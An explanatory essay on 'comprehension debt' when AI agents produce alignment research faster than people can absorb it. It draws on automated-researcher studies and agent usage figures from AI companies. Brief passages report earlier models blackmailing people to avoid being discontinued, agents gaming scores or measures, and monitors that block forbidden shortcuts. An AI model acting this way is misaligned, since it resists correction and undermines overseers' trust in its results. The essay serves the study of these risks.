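# Comprehension debt when AI agents generate alignment research faster than humans absorb it

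## What comprehension debt is

Comprehension debt is the gap between what a group relies on and what any person in it understands. Programmers adopted the term in 2025 to describe AI-written code that nobody on a team could explain. The same gap can open in alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend and checking whether they do. AI agents now do part of this research. They propose methods, run experiments and write up the results, and they can produce results faster than people can absorb them.

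Suppose a company wants its chatbot to stop abandoning correct answers when users dispute them, a fault researchers call sycophancy. It gives the problem to an AI agent, which a few days later delivers a training method consisting of about two thousand example conversations and a recipe for training on them. The model's score on a sycophancy benchmark (a standard set of test questions) rises from 55 to 90 out of 100, and its results in mathematics and general knowledge hold steady. The team reruns the training, gets the same score, and uses the method on its next model. Then somebody asks why it works. The agent's write-up has a page on that, but nobody has read it carefully, and the two people who skimmed it understood it differently.

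The case is hypothetical, but its parts are ordinary. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that design training methods against sycophancy, deception and eight other faults. The agents produce far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them.

People who write about alignment mostly use other terms for this worry. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the AI company Anthropic says that AI-made research could become an "alien science" that people can no longer verify, though it adds that its own staff could still interpret what their agents had done and why. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues write that solutions may rest on arguments humans cannot follow. Comprehension debt includes work that people cannot verify or follow, but also work that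 they could understand and have not yet studied.

### From technical debt to intellectual debt

Programmers have talked about technical debt, which lies in the code, since the early 1990s, when Ward Cunningham compared hasty code to a loan. A team that takes a shortcut ships its product sooner, but then has extra work whenever it changes the code around the shortcut. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2025) describes the principal as the work of modernising and tidying the code, and the interest as the extra complexity that slows maintenance and raises the risk of failure until that work is done.

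The law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain extended the metaphor to knowledge in a 2019 essay, *Intellectual Debt*, and a 2022 book chapter of the same title. Intellectual debt builds up when people use answers that work before anyone knows why they work. His model is drug discovery, where chemists try substances on mice, keep the ones that help and leave the mechanism for later. Aspirin dates from 1897, but by his account how it works went unexplained until 1995. The package leaflet for modafinil, a wakefulness drug, listed its mechanism as unknown.

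Aspirin was worth using during those 98 years, and Zittrain grants that such debt can be worth taking on. But he was troubled that machine learning spreads the drug-discovery pattern to almost every field of inquiry. In his account, people go into debt when they accept a model's answers "without independently trying to ascertain the theories that might animate them".

One of his three worries was that AI systems can behave unpredictably in unusual conditions. MIT undergraduates altered the pixels of a cat photograph so that it looked the same to people, but Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also 3D-printed and painted a turtle that was classified as a rifle from every angle. A classifier with some theory of cat features, such as ears and whiskers, would be harder to fool, or would at least make mistakes that people could foresee.

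Another problem is that unexplained systems interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned of a used book about flies on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller was pricing its copy at 0.9983 times a rival's price, and the rival was pricing at 1.27059 times the first seller's. Together, these rules raised both prices by about 27% a day, though each rule was simple and made sense on its own. Zittrain expected thousands of learned models, whose rules nobody can write down, to be much harder to predict in combination. Chen and colleagues note a similar problem in alignment, where training away one fault can make another worse. A team that applies ten unexplained methods to one model has 45 pairs of methods that might interact, as well as larger combinations.

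Zittrain also worries that researchers will stop looking for theory. A company with an answer that works may see no reason to pay for an explanation, and if funders also come to reward answers, academics will pursue answers too. He offers little evidence, mainly the complaint of one protein-folding researcher, after a machine learning model had overtaken the field, that conceptual papers earned far less prestige than big data sets. But the worry matters for any plan to use a result now and understand it later, because the plan depends on someone still wanting to understand the result.

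### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt in software

Sanglé-Ferrière (2025), in *The real problem with AI coding*, credits the term "comprehension debt" to Jason Gorman of the firm Codemanship. Gorman defines it as a debt that "occurs when teams produce code faster than they can understand it" (quoted in Duncan, 2025, *Comprehension Debt*). Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, defines it as the difference between the amount of code in a system and the amount that any human understands.

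Osmani also distinguished comprehension debt from technical debt. Programmers usually know when they take a shortcut, remember roughly where it is and can schedule the repair. Nobody decides to take on comprehension debt, because it builds up over hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine, the tests passed and another change was waiting. More tests help only up to a point, because nobody can write a test for behaviour they have not thought of. Osmani's example of such behaviour is an item on the screen turning completely transparent while a user drags it.

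Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, used the term "cognitive debt" in a February 2026 post. She had taught a course in which student teams built software products, and by week seven or eight one team could not make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to fit together. She drew on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who had argued decades earlier that a program is, beyond its source code, a theory in its developers' minds of what it does and how one could change it. The students had lost that theory, although they still had the code.

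Technical debt is in the code, intellectual debt is in answers that lack a theory, and comprehension or cognitive debt is in people's heads. Any one can exist without the others. A team may not understand the code it owns, even if that code is tidy and well built. A research group may rely on a result whose explanation is correct and complete but saved in a file that nobody has opened, in which case somebody can clear the debt by reading it. If no explanation exists anywhere, clearing the debt means doing the research. The company with the sycophancy method does not know which case it is in, because nobody has worked out whether the agent's page of reasons is right.

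Usage has not settled. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 articles, reports and papers, most of them by working programmers, and called the concept "loosely defined". They found that recent academic work tends to use comprehension debt for what an individual fails to understand and cognitive debt for what a whole team fails to understand. Gorman and Osmani do not follow this distinction. The collective sense is the important one for research that a whole company depends on. Storey argues in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) that no single person has to understand everything, provided the team members together understand enough to make changes safely. By that standard, one researcher who understands the sycophancy method clears the debt for all her colleagues while she remains on the team.

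Some programmers see nothing new in this, and developers have indeed always copied solutions they did not understand. In *Cognitive Debt Revisited* (2026), Storey addresses the objection, from Michael Würsch and others, that clear specifications, rigorous review and good documentation should prevent the loss of understanding. She agrees in principle, but argues that AI has made new code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams must now deliberately hold back if their understanding is to keep up.

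### Four levels of grasp

"Understanding" is too loose a word for something a group might want to keep track of. A person's grasp of a result can stand at any of four levels:

1. Knowing that somebody reported it. In the opening case, this person has heard that the score went from 55 to 90.
2. Being able to check it. This person can rerun the training, confirm the score, try a fresh set of questions and look through the code for cheating.
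3. Being able to explain it. This person can say what the training changed in the model, and why those particular examples changed it.
4. Being able to predict where it fails. This person can name in advance a situation in which the model will give way again, or do something worse, and turn out to be right.

The company's team has reached the second level. Its members came away from the write-up with two explanations. In one, the model has learned to consider whether the user's objection is true. In the other, it has learned to contradict anybody who objects. If the user in the benchmark is always wrong, both explanations predict a score of 90, and rerunning the benchmark won't distinguish them. Their predictions differ once a real user corrects a real mistake, because a model that contradicts by habit will defend its error. To guard against this, a human researcher's proposal against deception,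 reproduced by Chen and colleagues, includes control examples where the pressure points towards the truth, since a model that has only practised resisting may start contradicting users by reflex. Their agents also devised methods for the same fault, and the best of these pairs false premises with true ones in otherwise identical text.

Experiments with programmers show that people can complete a task without understanding it well. Tavantzis and colleagues cite a controlled study by Alakmeh and others in which people completed a task with an AI steering them, but were significantly worse at explaining what they had done and applying it elsewhere. Osmani describes a randomised trial in which 52 engineers learned a new software library. Those with an AI assistant took about as long as those without, but scored 50% on a comprehension quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest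 in debugging. Both studies tested individuals on short coding tasks, so the numbers do not carry over to a research group that works with a method for months.

Someone has absorbed a result when they reach the two upper levels, where they can say why it holds and predict where it would fail. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Tours*, applies the same standard to software, describing cognitive debt as the condition in which nobody can confidently "explain how a system works or predict the impact of a change". Prediction is harder than explanation and a better test, because a fluent explanation may be wrong. One programmer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues complained that AI will make up a confident-sounding reason when it should admit it doesn't know.

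An unread result is not yet a debt. It becomes one when somebody adopts it, which means building on it, training a model with it or citing it as evidence that a model is safe. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues proposed 1,601 methods, of which the study puts forward one for each of ten faults. The rest can lie unread for ever at no cost to anybody, unless someone starts to lean on them. (Failures count as well. A team that abandons a line of research because an agent reported that it did not work has adopted that report.)

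### Automated researchers, and crisp and fuzzy tasks

The plan to automate alignment research came before the systems that could do it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that his team wanted to hand over as many of its own alignment tasks as possible to an automated system. The team then wanted that system to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

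An automated alignment researcher, or AAR, is an AI agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and reports the results with little human help. Anthropic built its first ones by giving nine copies of its model Claude a workspace, a shared forum, code storage and a server that returned a score for each idea. In Chen and colleagues' later system, an agent begins each round by reading a literature survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts. It picks a method and writes a short paper explaining its plan and why it should work. A separate AI monitor reads the code and blocks forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trains the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and an evaluator scores the result. The rounds repeat for up to 48 hours.

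The agent has to commit to its short paper before it sees any score, so it cannot make up its reasons afterwards. People can also absorb its reasoning more easily from a few pages than from raw code. But the score tests only the method, which can succeed for a reason the paper never mentions.

How far a score can be trusted depends on the kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, follow Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer passes. A fuzzy task has no such test, so someone has to judge the result, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they would struggle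 to write down the rule. Others are hard, such as deciding what a research paper implies, and on the worst of these, people make systematic errors in judgement.

Fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment research. Researchers who want to improve a model's mathematics can give it problems and count the right answers, but they cannot test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They therefore measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network or the behaviour of weaker and safer models, and then judge what they can infer about the powerful model. In the opening case, whether the method raises the sycophancy score is a crisp question, but the company adopted the method to make its chatbot more honest, and whether a higher score means greater honesty is a fuzzy question.

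Anthropic deliberately chose a crisp problem for its first automated researchers, with a single number to improve, and acknowledged that most alignment problems are less neat. On its research blog, it calls crisp problems like this "outcome-gradable". Tasks that look crisp can also depend on judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent tries to provoke a model into bad behaviour. The agent has to use judgement to choose which behaviours to look for, build a setting for them, interpret what the model did and decide how to present it. A reader who is given only the final success rate can't see those choices.

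### Where the debt metaphor fits, and where it fails

Like a borrower, a team that adopts an unexplained method benefits first. Its model behaves better right away, and any problems come later, when the model meets conditions that the tests didn't cover or when somebody has to modify the method without knowing which parts matter. The principal is the task of finding out why the method works, and the interest is the extra checking and risk the team takes on until somebody does that. Borrowing can still be sensible, as it was with aspirin, which people used for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

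Unlike a borrower at a bank, a research group doesn't know the size of its debt. Explaining the sycophancy method might take an afternoon with the agent's write-up or a year of experiments. There may be no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. Zittrain takes seriously the philosopher David Weinberger's suggestion that some patterns in nature can't be reduced to a theory. Nobody keeps a record of what remains unexplained, either, which is why Zittrain wanted society to draw up a balance sheet of its intellectual debts.

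Comprehension debt also has no due date. Osmani is sure that everybody has to repay it eventually, and he says it accrues interest rapidly. Aspirin is an awkward case for him, since people took it safely enough for most of a century, relying on trials and experience without knowing how it worked. An unexplained training method might likewise never cause trouble, or it might cause trouble in its first week in a new setting, and the team can't tell which without the understanding it lacks. *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable* (2026), which criticizes the metaphor, goes further and argues that debt "you can refinance at zero percent is not really debt".

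Finally, comprehension debt has no lender. A bank checks a borrower's means, charges more for a risky loan and at some point refuses to lend. Nobody does this for a team that keeps adopting methods it can't explain, and adopting the fortieth feels no more burdensome than adopting the first. The people who benefit may also not be the ones who bear the consequences. Zittrain described society as the borrower, and a company that trains a chatbot with a method it can't explain passes much of the risk to the chatbot's users.

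## How the debt builds up, and how fast

A research group's comprehension debt can grow for as long as agents supply results worth adopting, because there is no lender to refuse it. The growth starts with a difference in speed. Osmani points out that a senior engineer could once review code faster than a junior engineer could write it. Reviews slowed the work, but they also taught people how the new code fitted with the old and spread that knowledge through the team. A junior engineer with an AI agent can now produce code faster than the senior engineer can review it.

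Anthropic has run into this in its own work, where, as The Decoder reports, human code review has become the new bottleneck. Research can take even longer to absorb, because a reader may need to know what the agent tried and dropped as well as what it delivered. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton describes spending more than a hundred hours on the logs of two agent runs of up to six days each. (The team wanted to know how the agents had failed, which probably takes longer than an ordinary review.)

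### From reading to sampling

Reviewers who fall behind can hold results back until they have read them, but then the group loses the speed it wanted from the agents. It is easier to read a sample and let the rest through.

Anthropic already relies on this kind of selection when it monitors its agents for dangerous behaviour. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. One automated system checks every action before it happens. Another reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. This may be a reasonable way to catch agents breaking the rules, but it doesn't check whether their findings are right.

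Sampling can work for findings too, up to a point. Suppose agents deliver 200 results in a month and the team reads 20 of them at random. If a third of the results share a fault, such as test questions that also appear in the training data, the team will almost certainly come across it. If only one result has the fault, the team will miss it nine times out of ten. The sample gives the team a fair idea of how good the agents' work is overall, but they still can't explain why any of the other 180 results hold.

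Volume also affects the results people do read. Bowkis and colleagues note that more research means more errors in total, and that reviewers under pressure to work quickly are less likely to catch them. Osmani also describes a problem after approval in software, where colleagues assume that whoever approved a piece of code understood it, which is no longer a safe assumption. The same could easily happen with the sycophancy method from the opening case. Two people skimmed the agent's write-up and raised no objection, and a colleague who joins six months later will see only that two people reviewed it.

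### Unread results underneath other results

Automated researchers learn from one another's work through shared forums, code and leaderboards. This saves a lot of repeated effort, but it also lets an agent build on a result before any person has looked at it.

Suppose one agent writes a filter that sorts conversations by whether the user's objection is true. A second agent uses the filter to build a set of training examples, and a third combines those examples with some of its own and gets the best score yet for reducing sycophancy. The company then adopts the third agent's method. That single decision relies on all three agents' results, but the write-up the manager reads may not mention the filter. If the filter tends to mistake confident objections for true ones, the company's chatbot will learn to give way to confident people.

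A fault in a measure spreads further than a fault in most tools, because agents work directly to score well on the measure. So far, people have mostly designed the measures. One example, from Bowkis and colleagues, is "performance gap recovered", the number that Anthropic's first automated researchers tried to raise. It applies when a weak model trains a stronger one. If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model could score 80 with ideal training, the gap is 20 points. A strong model that scores 75 after being trained by the weak one has recovered 15 of those points, or 0.75 of the gap.

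They expect agents to take over this job at a later stage of automation, and also to propose new lines of research. People would then judge the results and allocate money, much as a funding body does. Bowkis and colleagues think agent-made measures are more likely than human-made ones to contain flaws that are hard to spot, and any such flaw would carry over into all later research that optimised against the measure. For example, they describe an agent saving a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test might see the name, a mistake a person would be unlikely to make. Every method that agents then tuned on this test could look safer than it was.

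A sycophancy benchmark in which the user is always wrong would do similar damage. Forty methods might score well on it by teaching the model to contradict people, and a researcher could study several of them closely without noticing what they had in common. Their errors would also be correlated, so counting them as forty separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake. Studying the benchmark, however, would teach the researcher something about all forty. If people can read only a small part of what agents produce, the measures are a good place to start.

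### A simple model of the backlog

The debt changes each week by the number of results the group adopts minus the number it absorbs:

debt next week = debt this week + results adopted − results absorbed

The number of results that agents produce, whether 60 a week or 6,000, does not appear in the formula.

The figures in this example are illustrative. A group of 20 researchers can absorb 40 results a week, two per person, but it adopts 60. The backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 520 after 26 weeks. If the group then stops adopting new results, it needs 13 weeks to clear the backlog.

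Because the backlog grows by the difference between two rates, fairly small changes in either have a large effect. If the group doubles its adoption to 120 results a week, the backlog grows four times as fast and reaches 2,080 after 26 weeks. If adoption stays at 60 but the researchers can absorb only 30, the backlog reaches 780 and takes 26 weeks to clear once adoption stops, twice as long as before. Slowing adoption without stopping it reduces the backlog slowly, if at all. A group with 520 unabsorbed results that cuts its adoption to 40 a week will still have 520 a year later, and if it cuts to 30 it will need the whole year to clear them.

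The formula doesn't account for results that leave the debt because the group stops relying on them, for example after retiring the model that used them. It also doesn't account for absorbed results that can return to the debt when the person who absorbed them leaves. Finally, it treats every result as equally hard to absorb.

It also treats results as separate, which is a bigger simplification. In the illustrative group, a researcher needs half a week to absorb a result that depends on nothing unread. If the chatbot starts to misbehave and a researcher has to explain a method that rests on 30 other unread results, they have to work through 31 results, which would take one person about fifteen and a half weeks. Colleagues can share the reading, but somebody still has to understand how the results fit together.

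Dependence between results doesn't enlarge the backlog, which is still 520 results, or 260 weeks of one person's time, because people have to absorb each result only once, however many others depend on it. A group that works through the results from oldest to newest will spend the usual half week on each. Dependence is a problem when the group can't choose the order because something has gone wrong and it needs to understand a recent result now.

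Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could shorten the reading. An agent would periodically condense the lessons of a large body of work into a few new research outputs for people to read. To score these outputs, a separate agent would use them to predict the conclusions of the original work. If this worked, it would raise the absorption rate, perhaps by a lot. But it is only a proposal for further research, and people might be unable to use the outputs even if the second agent scored well with them.

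### Whether people keep the skill to judge

How much a group can absorb also depends on how well its members judge experiments. Many researchers learned to do this by running experiments, finding the bugs and being wrong about the cause. If agents do that work, newcomers may never acquire the skill, and experienced people may slowly lose it.

The trial with 52 engineers that Osmani cites tests a small part of this. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that AI use impaired the engineers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. According to Anthropic's own account of the trial, most of the engineers were junior, all had used Python at least weekly for over a year, and none knew Trio, the Python library they had to use. They had 35 minutes to build two features. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the correct solution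 if asked. All the engineers knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers also encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

Neither group could use AI during the quiz. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points that Anthropic describes as 17% lower. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred trials. The AI group saved hardly any time, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

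How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four engineers who left all the coding to it finished fastest and scored 39%. Another four, who used it mainly to find and fix their bugs, were the slowest and scored 24%. The seven who wrote the code themselves and asked only conceptual questions scored 65%, almost as well as the people without AI. Two more, who let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood, averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the engineers chose their own way of working, so perhaps the people who asked good questions would have done well anyway. Anthropic does not claim that the questions caused the higher scores.

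This applies partly to alignment researchers, who also have to learn something new to absorb an agent's result. Most of the engineers were junior, so the trial gives particular reason to worry about newcomers. It is much weaker evidence that experienced researchers will lose their judgement, because nobody in the trial had a relevant skill to lose and the quiz came minutes after the task. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work people already have the skills to do, while hindering them from gaining new skills.

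Longer-term evidence is hard to get. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. Usage records cover huge numbers of people, but they show people using existing skills and can't readily show whether anyone is forming new ones. The paper does not argue that AI has already eroded learning at scale.

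### What OpenAI has measured

Most of the published figures on agents inside AI companies are usage records. OpenAI has released two sets, *Research acceleration* in September 2026 and a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November.

Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every day of human work. In October they ran for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Calendar days include weekends, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the October rate comes to about 40 agent-workdays a week, against perhaps five human ones. Nobody can follow the reasoning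 of 16 agents at once, yet *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that over a tenth of researchers were running at least that many simultaneously by mid-October, and more than two-thirds were running at least four.

| OpenAI's measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day | 0.5 (May) | 5.7 |
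| Unaided success on tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Unaided success on tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | $1,500 (September) | $2,400 |

The success rates vary widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 25% when writing the code that serves models to users, and 29% when building the environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates models. So OpenAI's researchers already give agents some of the work that goes into making measures, and most of the time the agents can't finish it alone. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that even work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

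In the six months before OpenAI published its September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved at least one human intervention. Interventions take up researchers' time, but to correct an agent halfway through a task, a person has to work out what it is doing. As agents succeed unaided more often, researchers get more done but have fewer occasions to work this out.

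None of this measures how fast comprehension debt grows. The formula uses the number of results adopted and the number absorbed, while OpenAI's figures mainly measure effort and completed tasks. An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing anyone uses. If it successfully monitors a training run, it may leave nothing for people to absorb. OpenAI also warns that success rates may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they handed over.

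The figures also cover all of OpenAI's research, and "researcher" means anybody in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Alignment may be a small part of the total. At Anthropic, Mint reports, safety work took about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July. New hires and transfers raised OpenAI's documented workweeks on safety and alignment by 77% between January and September, which should have increased how much people could absorb. Agent time per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October. If the adoption of alignment results had grown even a quarter as much as agent time, it would have outpaced the increase in staff time, but there is no published count of adopted results.

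The most suggestive sign that researchers may be absorbing less is the decline of office hours at OpenAI. Several teams used to hold them to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them, because researchers now take such problems to agents. OpenAI considers this a bottleneck removed, and for the person with the broken experiment it surely is. But people also learn how a system works by helping colleagues fix it, and usage records capture little of that learning.

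Anthropic reports a similar shift, with Claude "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that the company uses "leads" to mean that the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's research and found the company's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's view that people remain in control of the process and that much of the gain comes from using AI as an assistant.

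Comprehension may depend more on who has the ideas than on how long the agents run, since a person who thinks of a method usually knows why it should work. OpenAI asked its researchers about two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

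People may overrate their own part in joint work, and these answers cover only the ideas that researchers thought worth naming. Still, the answers suggest that in late 2026 the unabsorbed part of OpenAI's safety work lay more in code and analysis than in its main ideas. In Chen and colleagues' system, the agents went further and devised the methods themselves, so when a team adopts one, nobody on it starts out knowing why it should work.

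## The case for using tested results before they are understood

Some builders of automated researchers think a team may reasonably adopt a method that none of its members can explain, provided the method has passed good tests. They seldom say this directly. They argue for automating alignment research early because there are too few human researchers, AI capabilities will keep advancing regardless, checking a result takes less time than finding it, and a good test can show whether a method works. If they are right, a team that insisted on understanding every result before using it would lose much of the benefit of the agents' work.

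### Too few people and too little time

According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times as many were by 2025. Most AI research still goes into making systems faster, smarter and cheaper. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write that they have many more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. In their view, time spent on well-defined problems takes researchers away from vaguer, riskier questions that need human judgement more.

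Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research adds that companies will automate their work on capabilities in any case. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (Hobbhahn, 2025), he urges researchers to use each AI system to make the next one safer as soon as it can help, because waiting would leave the next system less safe than it could have been. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that companies fear humanity will get "left in the dust" without AI doing safety work.

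Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has a smaller goal than aligning superintelligence directly. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That model could then work on aligning superintelligence. Because it would have roughly human abilities and work in its makers' own field, they could read and understand what it was doing.

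Leike's optimism rests largely on measurements. Anthropic audits a model by having an AI agent put it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, while another AI judges how it behaves. The company's models improved a great deal on this measure over six months in 2025. Earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Anthropic made some training data aimed at this kind of misbehaviour, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the measured rate of misbehaviour was essentially zero. Leike cites this fall as evidence but doesn't offer a theory of why the extra training worked.

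He also thinks that volume can make up for weak judgement. Agents could try many ideas, including plenty that an experienced researcher would have skipped. People could then filter the findings and have agents replicate the best ones many times. Replication would give people good reason to believe an effect was real, even if they couldn't say what caused it.

The plan depends on results being easier to check than to find. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leike said this was true of many tasks, including alignment research. An agent may need 150 attempts to find a training method that works well, but a person can check that method by training a model with it and looking at the score.

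This approach depends on how results are scored, as Hobbhahn recognises. People will have to choose among thousands of proposals with little time to understand any of them, and he expects some AIs to try to game the measure used. He therefore wants researchers to prepare robust measures in advance and reserve resources to work out how a model might be cheating. He also doubted that the models of 2025 could do research by themselves, rather than just run procedures that people had designed.

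Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. He also expects the work to change once models do things people can't follow, and to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". (Hill-climbing means making repeated changes and keeping those that raise a score.) So his argument is strongest during the limited period when people have not yet understood all the agents' results but could if they took the time. Both of Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers belong to that period.

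### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In Anthropic's April 2026 study, agents worked on a small version of the problem of supervising an AI smarter than its supervisor. A weak model acts as the supervisor and labels examples, getting some wrong, and a stronger model has to learn the task from those labels. In the main version, the models see two replies to a chat message and have to say which is better.

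If the strong student model copies its teacher faithfully, it copies the mistakes too. The agents had to find a training method that recovered the ability the student would have shown with correct labels. Their score was the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the student does no better than its teacher and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. The teacher had about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. These sizes are tiny by commercial standards, but they let the researchers finish each training run in under two hours.

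Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison is not quite even. The two people were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Eight hundred hours is also several times what two people can work in a week. More importantly, the agents could send predictions to the scoring server without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test more like practice material, since an agent could keep whatever happened to score well. The best evidence that the agents had found something real therefore comes from other tasks.

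The researchers had given each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the model or weighting examples differently. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although Anthropic reports that they still scored almost three times as high as the people. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning and coding made the agents perform worse. Without that workflow, they tended to test an idea with a small experiment before starting a full training run.

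### An intuitive method and an alien one

Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as intuitive and simple. EM Posterior, which scored 0.78, is fairly easy to follow. It assumes that the teacher's labels are sometimes wrong. It collects the strong student model's own judgments of each pair of replies, using several wordings and showing the replies in both orders. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, then combines the teacher's labels with the student's judgments to calculate the probability that each label is right. The student trains on those probabilities, and its improved judgments are used to refine the estimate of the teacher's errors. The cycle runs twice.

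The method they single out as alien is Overlap Density, which scored 0.75. It throws away half the training examples and trains the student normally on the rest. To decide which to keep, it looks at how the strong model represents each example internally, as a point in a space where similar examples lie close together. It then makes four measurements:

- whether a simple classifier, trained on other examples, can predict the teacher's label from the example's position
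- whether neighbouring examples have the same label
- whether the example has many close neighbours
- whether the teacher was moderately sure of the label, as opposed to very sure or very unsure

The method adds these up, giving each a weight, and keeps the top half while balancing the two possible answers.

The reasons for most of these steps are easy to see. For instance, a label that agrees with its neighbours is less likely to be a mistake. The preference for moderate confidence is odder. The agent justifies it in its notes by suggesting that a very confident teacher may be relying on a shortcut, but another of the agents' methods, which scored 0.68, starts by training only on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident about. Both methods beat the human result by a wide margin. A person can read both and still not know whether confident labels help or hurt, because each score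 measures a whole method rather than the effect of one step.

The agents did some of this separating themselves. Wen and colleagues found that they usually ran extensive ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see whether the score drops, so most of the useless components were gone by the end. A team can use ablations to learn which parts of a method matter on one dataset, but not why they matter or whether they would matter elsewhere.

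### Where the methods stopped working

The researchers tested two methods from the chat task on mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether solutions were right. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still about double what the best human-tuned method recovered in coding. The other method recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made the student worse at coding.

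Wen and colleagues could explain that last failure. The method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. That understanding would help someone predict where else the method would fail, but they report it as an explanation of a result they already had.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which replies people find helpful. Performance rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the idea the agents' most effective method, but the technical post, which is probably the better guide, identifies it as EM Posterior, one of several top performers. The post attributes the failure to the first step, because Sonnet 4's untrained judgments of the pairs were too weak to correct the teacher's labels.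 The researchers suspect that they asked for those judgments too crudely, allowing only a single-letter answer, and that letting the model reason first might have worked.

They tried only one idea, so the trial is weak evidence about the rest. Still, a team that had adopted EM Posterior because of its 0.78 would have gained nothing measurable. The researchers take this as a general warning that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on, and work elsewhere only if those features are present. Knowing which features a method exploits is a large part of absorbing it.

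### Reward hacking in April

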